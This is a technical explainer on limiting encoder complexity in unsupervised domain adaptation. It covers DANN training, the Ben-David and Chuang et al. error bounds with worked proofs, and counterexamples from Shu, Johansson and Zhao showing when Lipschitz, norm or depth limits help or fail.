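# Limiting the complexity of neural encoders in domain adaptation: Lipschitz constants, weight norms, depth and architecture

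## Domain adaptation and the part the encoder plays

In machine learning, domain adaptation means making a model work on data unlike its training data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a large collection of mail from current users and then used for a new user, who receives a different mix of mail. The current users' labelled mail is the source domain, and the new user's mail is the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner gets labelled examples from the source domain and only unlabelled examples from the target domain. This setting is common because labelling data costs more than collecting it.

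A convenient running example starts with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on a plain black background. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) made a second version, MNIST-M, by combining each digit with a random patch of a colour photograph. Each output pixel is the absolute difference between the digit's pixel and the photograph's, computed separately for red, green and blue, so the photograph shows through everywhere and appears inverted wherever the digit has ink. People read these digits almost as easily as the originals, but a network trained only on MNIST reached 52.25% accuracy on MNIST-M, against 95.96% for a network trained on labelled MNIST-M images. Adaptation is the attempt to close that gap of nearly 44 points using the MNIST-M images without their labels.

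A model $h$ takes an input $x$ and outputs a label. Its source risk $R_S(h)$ is the probability that it mislabels a random example from the source domain, and its target risk $R_T(h)$ is the same probability on the target domain. A neural network can be split into two parts, $h = f \circ g$, where the encoder $g$ turns the input into features, a list of numbers, and the predictor $f$ turns the features into a label. The usual baseline is a source-only model, such as the network with 52.25% above, which minimises source risk and ignores the target data.

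Many adaptation methods rest on one idea: if the encoder produces features that look alike on both domains, a predictor that works on source features should work on target features too. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019), in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations*, write the training problem as

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; R_S(f \circ g) + \alpha\, d\big(p_S^g,\, p_T^g\big).$$

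Here $p_S^g$ and $p_T^g$ are the distributions of source and target features, $d$ is a distance between distributions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the distance term relative to source risk. The distance term is called the latent divergence. The objective does not use target labels, so we can minimise it without them. But for the same reason, an encoder with enough freedom can make the two feature distributions coincide while mapping inputs to the wrong classes, for example by placing target images of the digit 3 on top of source images of the digit 8.

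### How DANN trains an encoder

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, is the best-known method of this kind, and most of the experiments on encoder complexity use it. It has three parts: an encoder, a label predictor, and a domain classifier that receives the features and outputs a probability that they came from the target domain. The domain classifier exists only to measure the latent divergence. If it can separate MNIST features from MNIST-M features, the two distributions differ; if even a good classifier does no better than a coin toss, they are close. Write $L_y$ for the loss on class labels and $L_d$ for the loss on domain labels. Ganin and colleagues look for a saddle point of

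$$E = L_y - \alpha L_d,$$

where the encoder and label predictor minimise $E$ and the domain classifier maximises it. With learning rate $\mu$ the updates are

$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_g} - \alpha\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_g}\Big),\qquad
\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f},\qquad
\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \mu\,\alpha\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_c},$$

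for the weights of the encoder, the label predictor and the domain classifier respectively. The minus sign inside the encoder's update does the work. It moves the encoder in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse.

In each training step on the digits, the program draws 64 labelled MNIST images and 64 unlabelled MNIST-M images and passes all 128 through the encoder. The MNIST features go to the label predictor, which yields $L_y$, and all the features go to the domain classifier, which yields $L_d$. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a single backward pass is enough to update the encoder, label predictor and domain classifier together. After training,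 only the encoder and label predictor are needed to classify new images.

In the image experiments, the adaptation weight $\alpha$ for the encoder follows $2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. It rises from 0 at the start to about 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 at the halfway point. An untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal, and the schedule limits its effect on the encoder early in training.

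Updating the encoder and the domain classifier simultaneously remains the general practice, according to *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021). Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, alternate the updates. They first update the domain classifier to separate the domains, then update the encoder with the domain labels swapped, which avoids the very small gradients that gradient reversal tends to give early in training. The change made training more stable in some of their initial experiments, though they advise practitioners to try both.

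On MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN reached 76.66% accuracy in 2015, closing somewhat over half of the gap between the source-only model and the model trained with target labels. In 2018, Shu and colleagues' DANN reached 94.6% with a different network, alternating updates and normalisation of each image's colour channels, and their full method reached 98.9%. Their source-only model with the same normalisation reached 59.9%, so most of the improvement since 2015 came from better adaptation rather than a better starting point. The 18-point difference between two implementations of one method is a reason for caution when attributing a gain to a single change in the encoder. DANN can also fail outright, as it did when Ganin and colleagues adapted from MNIST to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and it did no better than the source-only model's accuracy of about 25%.

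### The error bound behind the method

The theoretical case for aligning features comes from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for problems with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that training can choose from, for instance every setting of the weights of one fixed network. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

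The target risk is at most the source risk, plus a divergence between the domains, plus the best joint risk. The best joint risk is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single model in the class can reach,

$$\lambda_{\mathcal{H}} = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\,[R_S(h') + R_T(h')].$$

The divergence takes more explaining. Its definition is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim p_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

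In words: take two models from the class, find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs, and look for the pair for which those two rates differ most. Suppose the task is to decide whether a digit is a 7, and two networks disagree on 1% of MNIST images but on 41% of MNIST-M images. That pair alone makes the divergence at least 0.8 and so adds at least 0.4 to the bound. A larger class offers more pairs, so the divergence can only grow with the class. Its maximum is 2, at which point the bound exceeds 1 and is empty. (Chuang and colleagues drop both the factor 2 in the definition and the ½ in the bound, which leaves the same inequality.)

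To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest joint risk. If $h$ errs on a target image, then either $h^*$ errs on it too or the two models disagree, so the target risk of $h$ is at most the target risk of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target domain. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source domain by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On the source domain, they disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

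Without target labels, a practitioner can measure the source risk on held-out source data and estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs from both domains. To estimate the divergence, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate on equal numbers of each is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. Strictly, this requires the best classifier in the class of disagreements between pairs of models, which is usually impossible to compute. Any weaker classifier makes more errors and so gives too low an estimate. Finite samples add a further correction to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow. The best joint risk can't be computed without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a low best joint risk as a condition for adaptation, because if no model in the class does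 well on both domains, there is no hope of finding a good target model by training on the source. For MNIST and MNIST-M it is probably small, since the same shapes carry the same labels in both.

To get from this bound to DANN, one applies it to the features instead of the raw inputs. With the encoder $g$ held fixed, the class of models shrinks to the class $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors, and the bound becomes

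$$R_T(f \circ g) \le R_S(f \circ g) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}}(p_S^g, p_T^g) + \lambda_{\mathcal{F}}(g).$$

The domain-invariant objective minimizes source risk and the divergence between source and target features. It leaves out $\lambda_{\mathcal{F}}(g)$, the lowest joint risk that any predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve on top of the encoder $g$, which changes as $g$ trains.

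Ganin and colleagues saw a sign of this on Amazon product reviews. They tested features from an earlier method, a stack of autoencoders that learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. These features made the product categories easier to tell apart than raw word counts did, yet classifiers adapted better with them. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only an upper bound, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict it. The new features probably raised the divergence but lowered the best joint risk by more.

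The bound predicts the actual target error poorly. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, estimated source risk plus divergence for source-only models on twelve pairs of digit domains and compared the sum with the true target risk. The estimates were off by 0.45 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tended to be too high. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for estimating the error.

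### Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and weight norms

If freedom in the encoder is the trouble, one needs ways to measure it. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch a distance. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and for that multiplication, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of $W$, which equals its largest singular value.

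Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41, and $W$ sends it to $(3, 9)$, of length 9.49, a stretch of 6.71. The vector $(1, -1)$ has the same length but goes to $(3, -1)$, of length 3.16, a stretch of 2.24. These are the two extremes. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

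which are 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. That is more than any single entry of the matrix, because the entries reinforce one another in the direction $(1,1)$.

The most familiar weight norm, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. A matrix with two 5s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of only 5. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a cap on it also caps the spectral norm. Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, though often a loose one.

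A cap on an encoder's Lipschitz constant limits how far apart two similar images can be in feature space, but it doesn't stop the encoder from mapping different images to nearby points. For example, an encoder that maps every digit image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

### Four ways to limit an encoder

One way to make an encoder less flexible is to bound its Lipschitz constant, so that small changes in an image cause only small changes in its features. Another is to penalise a weight norm, which measures either the size of the weights or their distance from a reference point, such as their values before training. A third is to use fewer layers, or to keep the same network and align the domains at an earlier layer, which makes the encoder shorter and the predictor longer. A fourth is to choose an architecture with a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some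 functions over others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so shifting a digit sideways shifts its features but otherwise changes them little. A fully connected network lacks this constraint and would have to learn the regularity from data.

Chuang and colleagues (2019) show that the target risk depends on how rich the class of encoders is, and they recommend choosing the least complex class that can still reduce the latent divergence. To do this, they suggest regularising the encoder's Lipschitz constant or weight norms, limiting the number of layers, or building in a bias through the architecture, as in convolutional networks. These suggestions are reasonable inferences from the bound, but the passage proposing them gives no theorem that connects a particular Lipschitz constant or weight norm to the target risk.

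Chuang and colleagues trained DANN on Amazon reviews, on digits and on Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office object. They varied the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer, and whether the encoder was convolutional or fully connected, but did not test the Lipschitz constraints or weight norms mentioned in the passage. The 2020 paper keeps the bound and those experiments, moves the fully connected comparison to an appendix, and drops the advice about Lipschitz constants and weight norms.

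Shu and colleagues had already raised this concern in 2018. They argued that matching feature distributions is a weak constraint when the encoder has high capacity and the two domains do not overlap. They guessed that domain-adversarial training works in practice because real convolutional networks have finite capacity and are trained by stochastic gradient descent, and they left the theory of that case as an open problem.

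Research on unsupervised domain adaptation has since moved towards large pretrained networks. *Unified modality separation* (2025) proposes a framework built on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data for many uses. When such a network supplies the features, pretraining settles much of the encoder's behaviour before adaptation begins. The closest case in the 2019 experiments is the Office-31 test, where Chuang and colleagues took features from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and varied only the layers they added on top. Their digit encoders were small convolutional networks.

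## What the error bounds say about the size of the encoder class

In 2018, Shu and colleagues worked out what domain-invariant training allows when the encoder can be any function. They considered two classes and domains with disjoint supports, meaning that no input can occur in both domains. MNIST and MNIST-M come close to having disjoint supports, since MNIST contains no colour images.

Let $A$ be the set of source inputs that the best source classifier puts in class 1. Choose any set $B$ of target inputs whose probability in the target domain equals the probability of $A$ in the source domain, and define

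$$g(x) = \begin{cases}(1,\dots,1) & \text{if } x \in A \cup B,\\ (0,\dots,0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The features take the same two values with the same probabilities on both domains, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing. A predictor that outputs 1 for the vector of ones has the lowest possible source risk. But nothing links $B$ to the true target labels. If the classes are equally common in both domains, $B$ can be the set of all target inputs of class 0, and the model then mislabels every one of them.

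Suppose there are only ten target images, five of each class. The encoder can send any five of them to the vector of ones, which gives 252 choices, and all of them are optimal under the training objective. Yet one choice classifies all ten images correctly, one gets all ten wrong, and the average error over the 252 is one half.

The construction also makes the Ben-David bound vacuous, because the divergence is at its maximum even among models with perfectly matched features. To show this, Shu and colleagues build two encoders of the kind above, which share the same $A$ but use complementary halves of the target domain as $B$. The resulting classifiers agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. This undermines a common justification for domain-invariant training, that models with matched features have a smaller divergence because they form a smaller class than all models.

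The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the two domains do not overlap and that the encoder can pick out any set $B$. An input that can occur in both domains gets the same features in both, so any overlap would tie part of the target data to source labels. No real network can pick out an arbitrary set $B$, and it remains unclear how much freedom is too much for an encoder.

### A linear encoder against an unrestricted one

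Chuang and colleagues (2019) give an example in the plane in which limiting the encoder fixes the problem. The encoder outputs a single number, the source and target supports are disjoint, and the proportion of class 1 is $2\epsilon$ higher in the source domain than in the target. In a concrete version, the data form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with $x_1 = +1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 0, and $x_2 = +1$ for the source domain and $-1$ for the target. Class 1 makes up $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ of the source and $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ of the target, which is 55% and 45% for $\epsilon = 0.05$. The latent divergence is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions, and $\alpha = 1$.

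The best linear encoder keeps $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Its source risk is 0. Its feature is $+1$ for 55% of source inputs and 45% of target inputs, so the divergence and the whole objective both equal $0.10 = 2\epsilon$. Every linear encoder that gives any weight to $x_2$, or that ignores both coordinates, has an objective of at least 0.45. The best encoder's target risk is also 0, because $x_1$ separates the classes in the target domain too.

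Now drop the restriction and take $g(x) = x_1x_2$. On the source this equals $x_1$, and on the target it equals $-x_1$. The feature $+1$ now turns up in 55% of source inputs, all of class 1, and in 55% of target inputs, all of class 0. The distributions coincide, the source risk is 0, the objective is 0, and the target risk is 1. Given the choice, training prefers this encoder to the one that works. (An exact flip needs class 0 to be as common in the target as class 1 is in the source. With other proportions the worst target risk falls somewhat short of 1.)

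### The bound with an embedding complexity term

The earlier form of the bound, for a fixed encoder, reflects this failure because its last term, $\lambda_{\mathcal F}(g)$, equals 1 for $x_1x_2$. But computing that term requires target labels. Chuang and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the encoder class $\mathcal G$, which the practitioner chooses before training.

Write $R_S(h,h')$ and $R_T(h,h')$ for the rates at which two models disagree on source and target inputs. With the factor 2 left out, every divergence below lies between 0 and 1. The embedding complexity term is

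$$C(\mathcal F,\mathcal G) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F;\; g,g'\in\mathcal G}\big|R_S(fg,fg') - R_T(fg,fg')\big| .$$

It compares two models that share a predictor and differ only in their encoders, and looks for the pair whose rates of disagreement on the two domains lie furthest apart. Write $D(g)$ for the latent divergence $d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(p_S^g,p_T^g)$ of an encoder $g$. For every $f \in \mathcal F$ and $g\in\mathcal G$, the theorem then reads

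$$R_T(fg) \le R_S(fg) + D(g) + C(\mathcal F,\mathcal G) + \lambda_{\mathcal{FG}}(g),$$

$$\lambda_{\mathcal{FG}}(g) = \inf_{f'\in\mathcal F,\,g'\in\mathcal G}\big[\,2R_S(f'g) + R_S(f'g') + R_T(f'g')\,\big].$$

The terms are source risk, latent divergence, embedding complexity and a variant of the best joint risk. In this variant, the encoder under training needs to do well only on the source domain, where labels exist.

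The proof uses one fact four times. If two models disagree on an input, at least one of them disagrees with any third model there, so rates of disagreement obey the triangle inequality. Let $f^*$ and $g^*$ attain the infimum in $\lambda_{\mathcal{FG}}(g)$. Write $h$ for the model $fg$, $h^*$ for $f^*g^*$, and $m$ for the model in between, $f^*g$. Go from $h$ to $h^*$ in two steps, changing the predictor before the encoder:

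$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h,m) + R_T(m,h^*) + R_T(h^*).$$

The models $h$ and $m$ share an encoder, so their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most the latent divergence. On the source they disagree only where one of them errs:

$$R_T(h,m) \le R_S(h) + R_S(m) + D(g).$$

The models $m$ and $h^*$ share a predictor, so here the gap between the domains is at most the embedding complexity term:

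$$R_T(m,h^*) \le R_S(m) + R_S(h^*) + C(\mathcal F,\mathcal G).$$

Adding these up gives the theorem, and the two copies of $R_S(m)$ explain the factor 2.

As $\mathcal G$ grows, $C(\mathcal F,\mathcal G)$ cannot fall, because the supremum runs over more pairs. It is 0 for a class with a single encoder and 1 for the unrestricted class of Shu and colleagues. The latent divergence of any particular encoder does not change, but a larger class may contain an encoder with a smaller divergence, so training may reach a lower value. The last term also cannot rise as the class grows. This trade-off is the reason for the advice to pick the smallest class that can still align the domains.

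We can apply this theorem to the square of clusters, using threshold predictors, which output 1 when the feature exceeds some number $t$.

| Encoders allowed | Threshold $t$ | Encoder in use | Source risk | Latent divergence | Embedding complexity | Last term | Bound | True target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | any | $x_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| all | any | $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
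| linear | fixed at 0 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all | fixed at 0 | $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $t$ is free, even linear encoders push the complexity term to its maximum. With $t = -\tfrac12$, for example, the encoder $x_2$ makes the model output 1 on the source and 0 on the target, while $x_2/10$ makes it output 1 everywhere. The two models agree on all source inputs and on no target input, and the bound is slightly worse for the encoder that works than for the one that fails. If $t$ is fixed at 0 and no linear encoder maps a cluster exactly to 0, opposite corners of the square always get opposite labels. Any two linear encoders then disagree equally often on both domains, so the complexity term is 0 and the bound is exact for both encoders. So in this example, limiting the encoder improves the bound only if the predictor is restricted as well.

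Capping the encoder's Lipschitz constant changes none of the terms of the bound if the predictor class contains every rescaled copy of its members, as the class of linear layers without a weight penalty does. The predictor can then undo any shrinking of the encoder's output. For example, multiplying $x_1x_2$ by 0.001 makes its Lipschitz constant on the square a thousand times smaller, but a threshold at 0 still gives the same labels.

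With real networks, the complexity term is probably almost always close to 1. Telling MNIST from MNIST-M is easy, and an encoder that can detect a photographic background can use that background to switch the classes in one domain only. Chuang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such bounds are useful for intuition but hard to compute. The theorem supports the direction of their advice but gives no threshold.

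### Dividing a network into encoder and predictor

The same trade-off appears inside a single network of fixed size. A network with $N$ layers splits into encoder and predictor in $N-1$ ways. Let $g_i$ be the first $i$ layers and $f_i$ the rest, with classes $\mathcal G_i$ and $\mathcal F_i$. Chuang and colleagues prove that for $i \le j$

$$C(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal G_i) \le C(\mathcal F_j,\mathcal G_j), \qquad d_{\mathcal F_i\Delta\mathcal F_i}(p_S^{g_i},p_T^{g_i}) \ge d_{\mathcal F_j\Delta\mathcal F_j}(p_S^{g_j},p_T^{g_j}).$$

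Aligning the domains at a later layer raises the embedding complexity term and lowers the latent divergence.

The proof only moves the middle layers between the predictor and the encoder. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the class of functions that layers $i+1$ to $j$ can compute. Every predictor in $\mathcal F_i$ has the form $fq$ with $f\in\mathcal F_j$ and $q\in\mathcal Q$, and every encoder in $\mathcal G_j$ has the form $qg$ with $g\in\mathcal G_i$. For the split at layer $i$, the complexity term compares $fqg$ with $fqg'$, where both models must use the same middle layers because these belong to the shared predictor. For the split at layer $j$, it compares $fqg$ with $fq'g'$, where the middle layers may differ. The second set of pairs contains the first, so its supremum is at least as large. The latent divergence is instead at least as large at layer $i$, because there the middle layers vary along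 with the layers above them, while at layer $j$ they belong to the fixed encoder.

Because one term falls and the other rises, the best layer may be somewhere in the middle, but this isn't guaranteed. The sum could fall or rise throughout, and the proposition leaves out the last term of the bound. All $N-1$ bounds hold at once, whichever layer the practitioner aligned, so the smallest of them applies. The argument for adding layers to the encoder while keeping the predictor fixed is similar, but the complexity term is guaranteed to rise with depth only if a new layer can copy its input unchanged. Otherwise, the deeper class need not contain the shallower one.

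### Two encoders of the same size

A small encoder class does not guarantee successful adaptation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the class has only two encoders. The inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between $-1$ and 1. The source domain covers the upper-left and lower-right quadrants uniformly, and the target domain covers the other two. In both domains the label is 1 when $x_2 > 0$. Each encoder keeps one of the two coordinates, and the predictor applies a threshold to it in either direction.

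| Quadrant | Domain | True label | Prediction from $x_2$ (1 if $x_2>0$) | Prediction from $x_1$ (1 if $x_1<0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper left | source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lower right | source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper right | target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lower left | target | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On each domain, each coordinate spreads evenly from $-1$ to 1, so the latent divergence is 0 whichever one the encoder keeps. The source risk is 0 for both as well. But the target risk is 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_1$. (The printed example uses the threshold $z>0$ for both coordinates. With $x_1$ the inequality has to point the other way to fit the source labels.)

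The two encoders have weight matrices $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each is a single layer with spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, so no cap on depth or on any of these quantities can allow one encoder and exclude the other. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights could favour $x_2$, but only if the starting weights are already closer to $(0, 1)$ than to $(1, 0)$, and choosing them that way requires knowing part of the answer.

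A better algorithm would not help. If the true rule were "class 1 when $x_1 < 0$", the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data would look exactly the same, but $x_1$ would be the right choice. Johansson and colleagues state the general principle that no method can identify the target labels when two labellings fit all the observations and assumptions but differ on the target domain. That happens here even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains and the encoder class contains an encoder that is both domain-invariant and perfectly predictive.

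The problem does show up in Chuang and colleagues' theorem. With the predictor "1 if $z>0$", the two encoders disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the embedding complexity term is 1, its maximum, even though the class contains only two encoders. The term measures how much the disagreement between two encoders in a class can differ between the domains. Depth, norms and parameter counts are at best rough proxies for this.

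### What a non-invertible encoder loses

In this example, source and target inputs follow the same labelling rule, but their features do not. The source inputs with $x_1 = 0.5$ all lie in the lower right and have label 0, while the target inputs with $x_1 = 0.5$ all lie in the upper right and have label 1. This can happen whenever an encoder maps different inputs to the same feature value, because the two domains may contain those inputs in different proportions.

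Johansson and colleagues measure the effect with a quantity $\eta$. After two terms in their definition cancel, it is

$$\eta = \mathbb E_{z\sim p_T^g}\Big[\Pr_{y\sim p_T(y|z)}\big[f(z)\ne y\big] - \Pr_{y\sim p_S(y|z)}\big[f(z)\neq y\big]\Big].$$

The term $\eta$ is the actual target risk minus the risk the model would have if each feature value had the same labels on the target as on the source. For $x_1$ it is $1 - 0 = 1$, and for $x_2$ it is 0. Their bound on the target risk adds $\eta$ to two quantities that need no target labels. One is the source risk with each example reweighted by $p_T^g(z)/p_S^g(z)$, computed only where the source density is high enough for this ratio to be reliable. The other measures how much of the target data falls where the source density is low. For $x_1$ both of these are 0 and $\eta$ is 1, so the bound is exact, but all of the target risk comes from $\eta$,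 which cannot be observed without target labels.

If the encoder is invertible and the labelling rule is the same in both domains, $\eta$ is 0. Limits on complexity do not make the encoder invertible, since a constant encoder satisfies any Lipschitz cap and merges every input. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, for suitably smooth problems, $\eta$ grows as the encoder becomes less invertible. They suggest a reconstruction loss, which penalises the encoder when a second network cannot recover the input from the features. But they point out that an invertible encoder can't increase the overlap between the domains. Aligning digits on plain and photographic backgrounds requires discarding whatever distinguishes the two domains, so strictly requiring invertibility would prevent adaptation as well as bad alignments.

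### Where fewer bends help, and where they hurt

Limiting the encoder's complexity does not help in the variable-selection example, but it can help in others. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives one in which inputs are single numbers. The source domain is uniform between $-1$ and 0, with label 1 above $-\tfrac12$. The target domain is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A model that outputs 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ makes no errors on either domain. But an encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, with opposite labels at every point, so every predictor that uses this encoder has source risk plus target risk equal to 1.

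Joining this encoder's two pieces with a line that falls from 1 to 0 across the empty gap gives a continuous function with slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But the function $|x-\tfrac12|$, which folds the line at the middle of the gap, is a good encoder with the same Lipschitz constant. It sends both domains evenly onto the interval from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac32$, and class 1 lies below 1 on both. A cap on the Lipschitz constant therefore either allows both encoders or excludes both.

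Counting bends distinguishes the fold, which has one, from the harmful encoder, which has two. Apart from constants, the fold at $\tfrac12$ (up to shifting and rescaling) is the only piecewise-linear function with a single bend that aligns these domains. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and a direct linear connection from input to output, each hidden unit adds one bend. Such an encoder with a single hidden unit can therefore fit the source labels and align the domains only with the fold.

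If the target labels are reversed, however, so that class 1 lies above $\tfrac32$, the two-bend encoder is correct and the fold mislabels every target input. The narrow encoder then fails where the wider one could succeed. The source labels and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in the two versions of the problem, so preferring the simpler encoder therefore assumes that the true correspondence between the domains is also simple. This assumption seems reasonable for digits, because putting a photograph behind a 3 changes the colours and leaves the shape mostly unchanged, but no bound establishes it for a new pair of domains.

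### Unequal class proportions

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which concerns domains whose classes occur in different proportions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Write $p^Y$ for the distribution of labels. If the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do, then

$$R_S(fg) + R_T(fg) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(p_S^Y,p_T^Y) - d_{JS}(p_S^g,p_T^g)\Big)^2 .$$

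The proof is short. The model computes its predictions from the features alone, so the distributions of predictions on the two domains differ by no more than the features do. The distance between true and predicted labels on one domain is at most the square root of the risk there. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_{JS}(p_S^Y,p_T^Y) \le \sqrt{R_S(fg)} + d_{JS}(p_S^g,p_T^g) + \sqrt{R_T(fg)},$$

and since $(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2 \le 2(a+b)$, the result follows.

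Suppose class 1 makes up 90% of the source domain and 10% of the target, and the encoder matches the features exactly. The theorem then implies that the source and target risks sum to at least about 0.27. An elementary argument raises this lower bound to 0.8. With identical features, any predictor outputs class 1 at the same rate on both domains, so its rates must differ from the true proportions by a total of at least 0.8, and the error on each domain is at least as large as the difference there. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't the tightest. In their one-dimensional example it gives 0, although the true sum is 1.

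This theorem holds for every encoder and, by a corollary, even when each domain has its own encoder. A smaller encoder class therefore can't reduce the lower bound on the error at a given latent divergence. It can only help by stopping the features from matching completely, as the linear encoder did in the square of clusters. That encoder left a divergence of 0.10, exactly the difference in class proportions, so the bound allows zero error on both domains. A smaller weight $\alpha$ or stopping training earlier might achieve the same thing without changing the architecture.

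*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the lower bound that minimising source error on invariant features is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. I think this is stronger than the theorem supports, because the theorem gives a minimum for the error but does not determine its actual value.

The lower bound is small when the differences are small. At 55% and 45%, the elementary argument gives 0.1, and reaching that would be an improvement for many methods.

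The theorem has some experimental support. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on transfers between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of scanned postal digits, whose class proportions all differ. In four transfers, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then fell gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. That fits the theorem, but overfitted alignment could produce the same curve even with equal proportions. Johansson and colleagues varied the proportions directly by keeping MNIST as the source and removing one digit class after another from the target, which was either MNIST itself or MNIST-M. DANN got steadily worse as the proportions diverged, and on MNIST-M it ended up no better than a source-only model.

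They also froze the trained encoders and fitted new predictors using target labels. These predictors did almost as well as a network trained on target labels throughout. So the features still separated the target classes, but the original predictor's boundaries were in the wrong places. The coordinate $x_1$ in the variable-selection example behaves the same way, since it predicts the target label perfectly once the inequality is reversed.

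Differences in class proportions can't explain every failure. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on new backgrounds, so its class proportions are nearly the same as MNIST's and the floor is close to 0. Chuang and colleagues still found that deep encoders hurt performance on this pair, which suggests that the alignment swapped classes.

### Restricting something other than the encoder

If the trouble is that the data permit several alignments, one can also attack it without shrinking the encoder class. Zhang and Harada (2019), in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, put the true labelling functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ of the two domains into the bound. They prove that

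$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + R_T(f_S,f_T) + R_S(f_S,f_T) + R_T(h,f_S) - R_S(h,f_T).$$

Since $f_T$ is unknown, they train against the worst pair of candidates within a restricted set. The candidate for $f_S$ must classify the source data well, while the candidate for $f_T$ must classify it only as well as the practitioner requires. They do not restrict the encoder. They report higher accuracy than competing methods on nearly all of their digit transfers.

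The method still needs an assumption about the target labels, which now enters through the setting chosen for $f_T$. In the square of clusters, the bound cannot distinguish the encoder $x_1$ from the flipped encoder $x_1x_2$ under either setting. If the candidate for $f_T$ must fit the source perfectly, neither encoder incurs a penalty, and if the candidate is unconstrained, both incur a penalty of 1.

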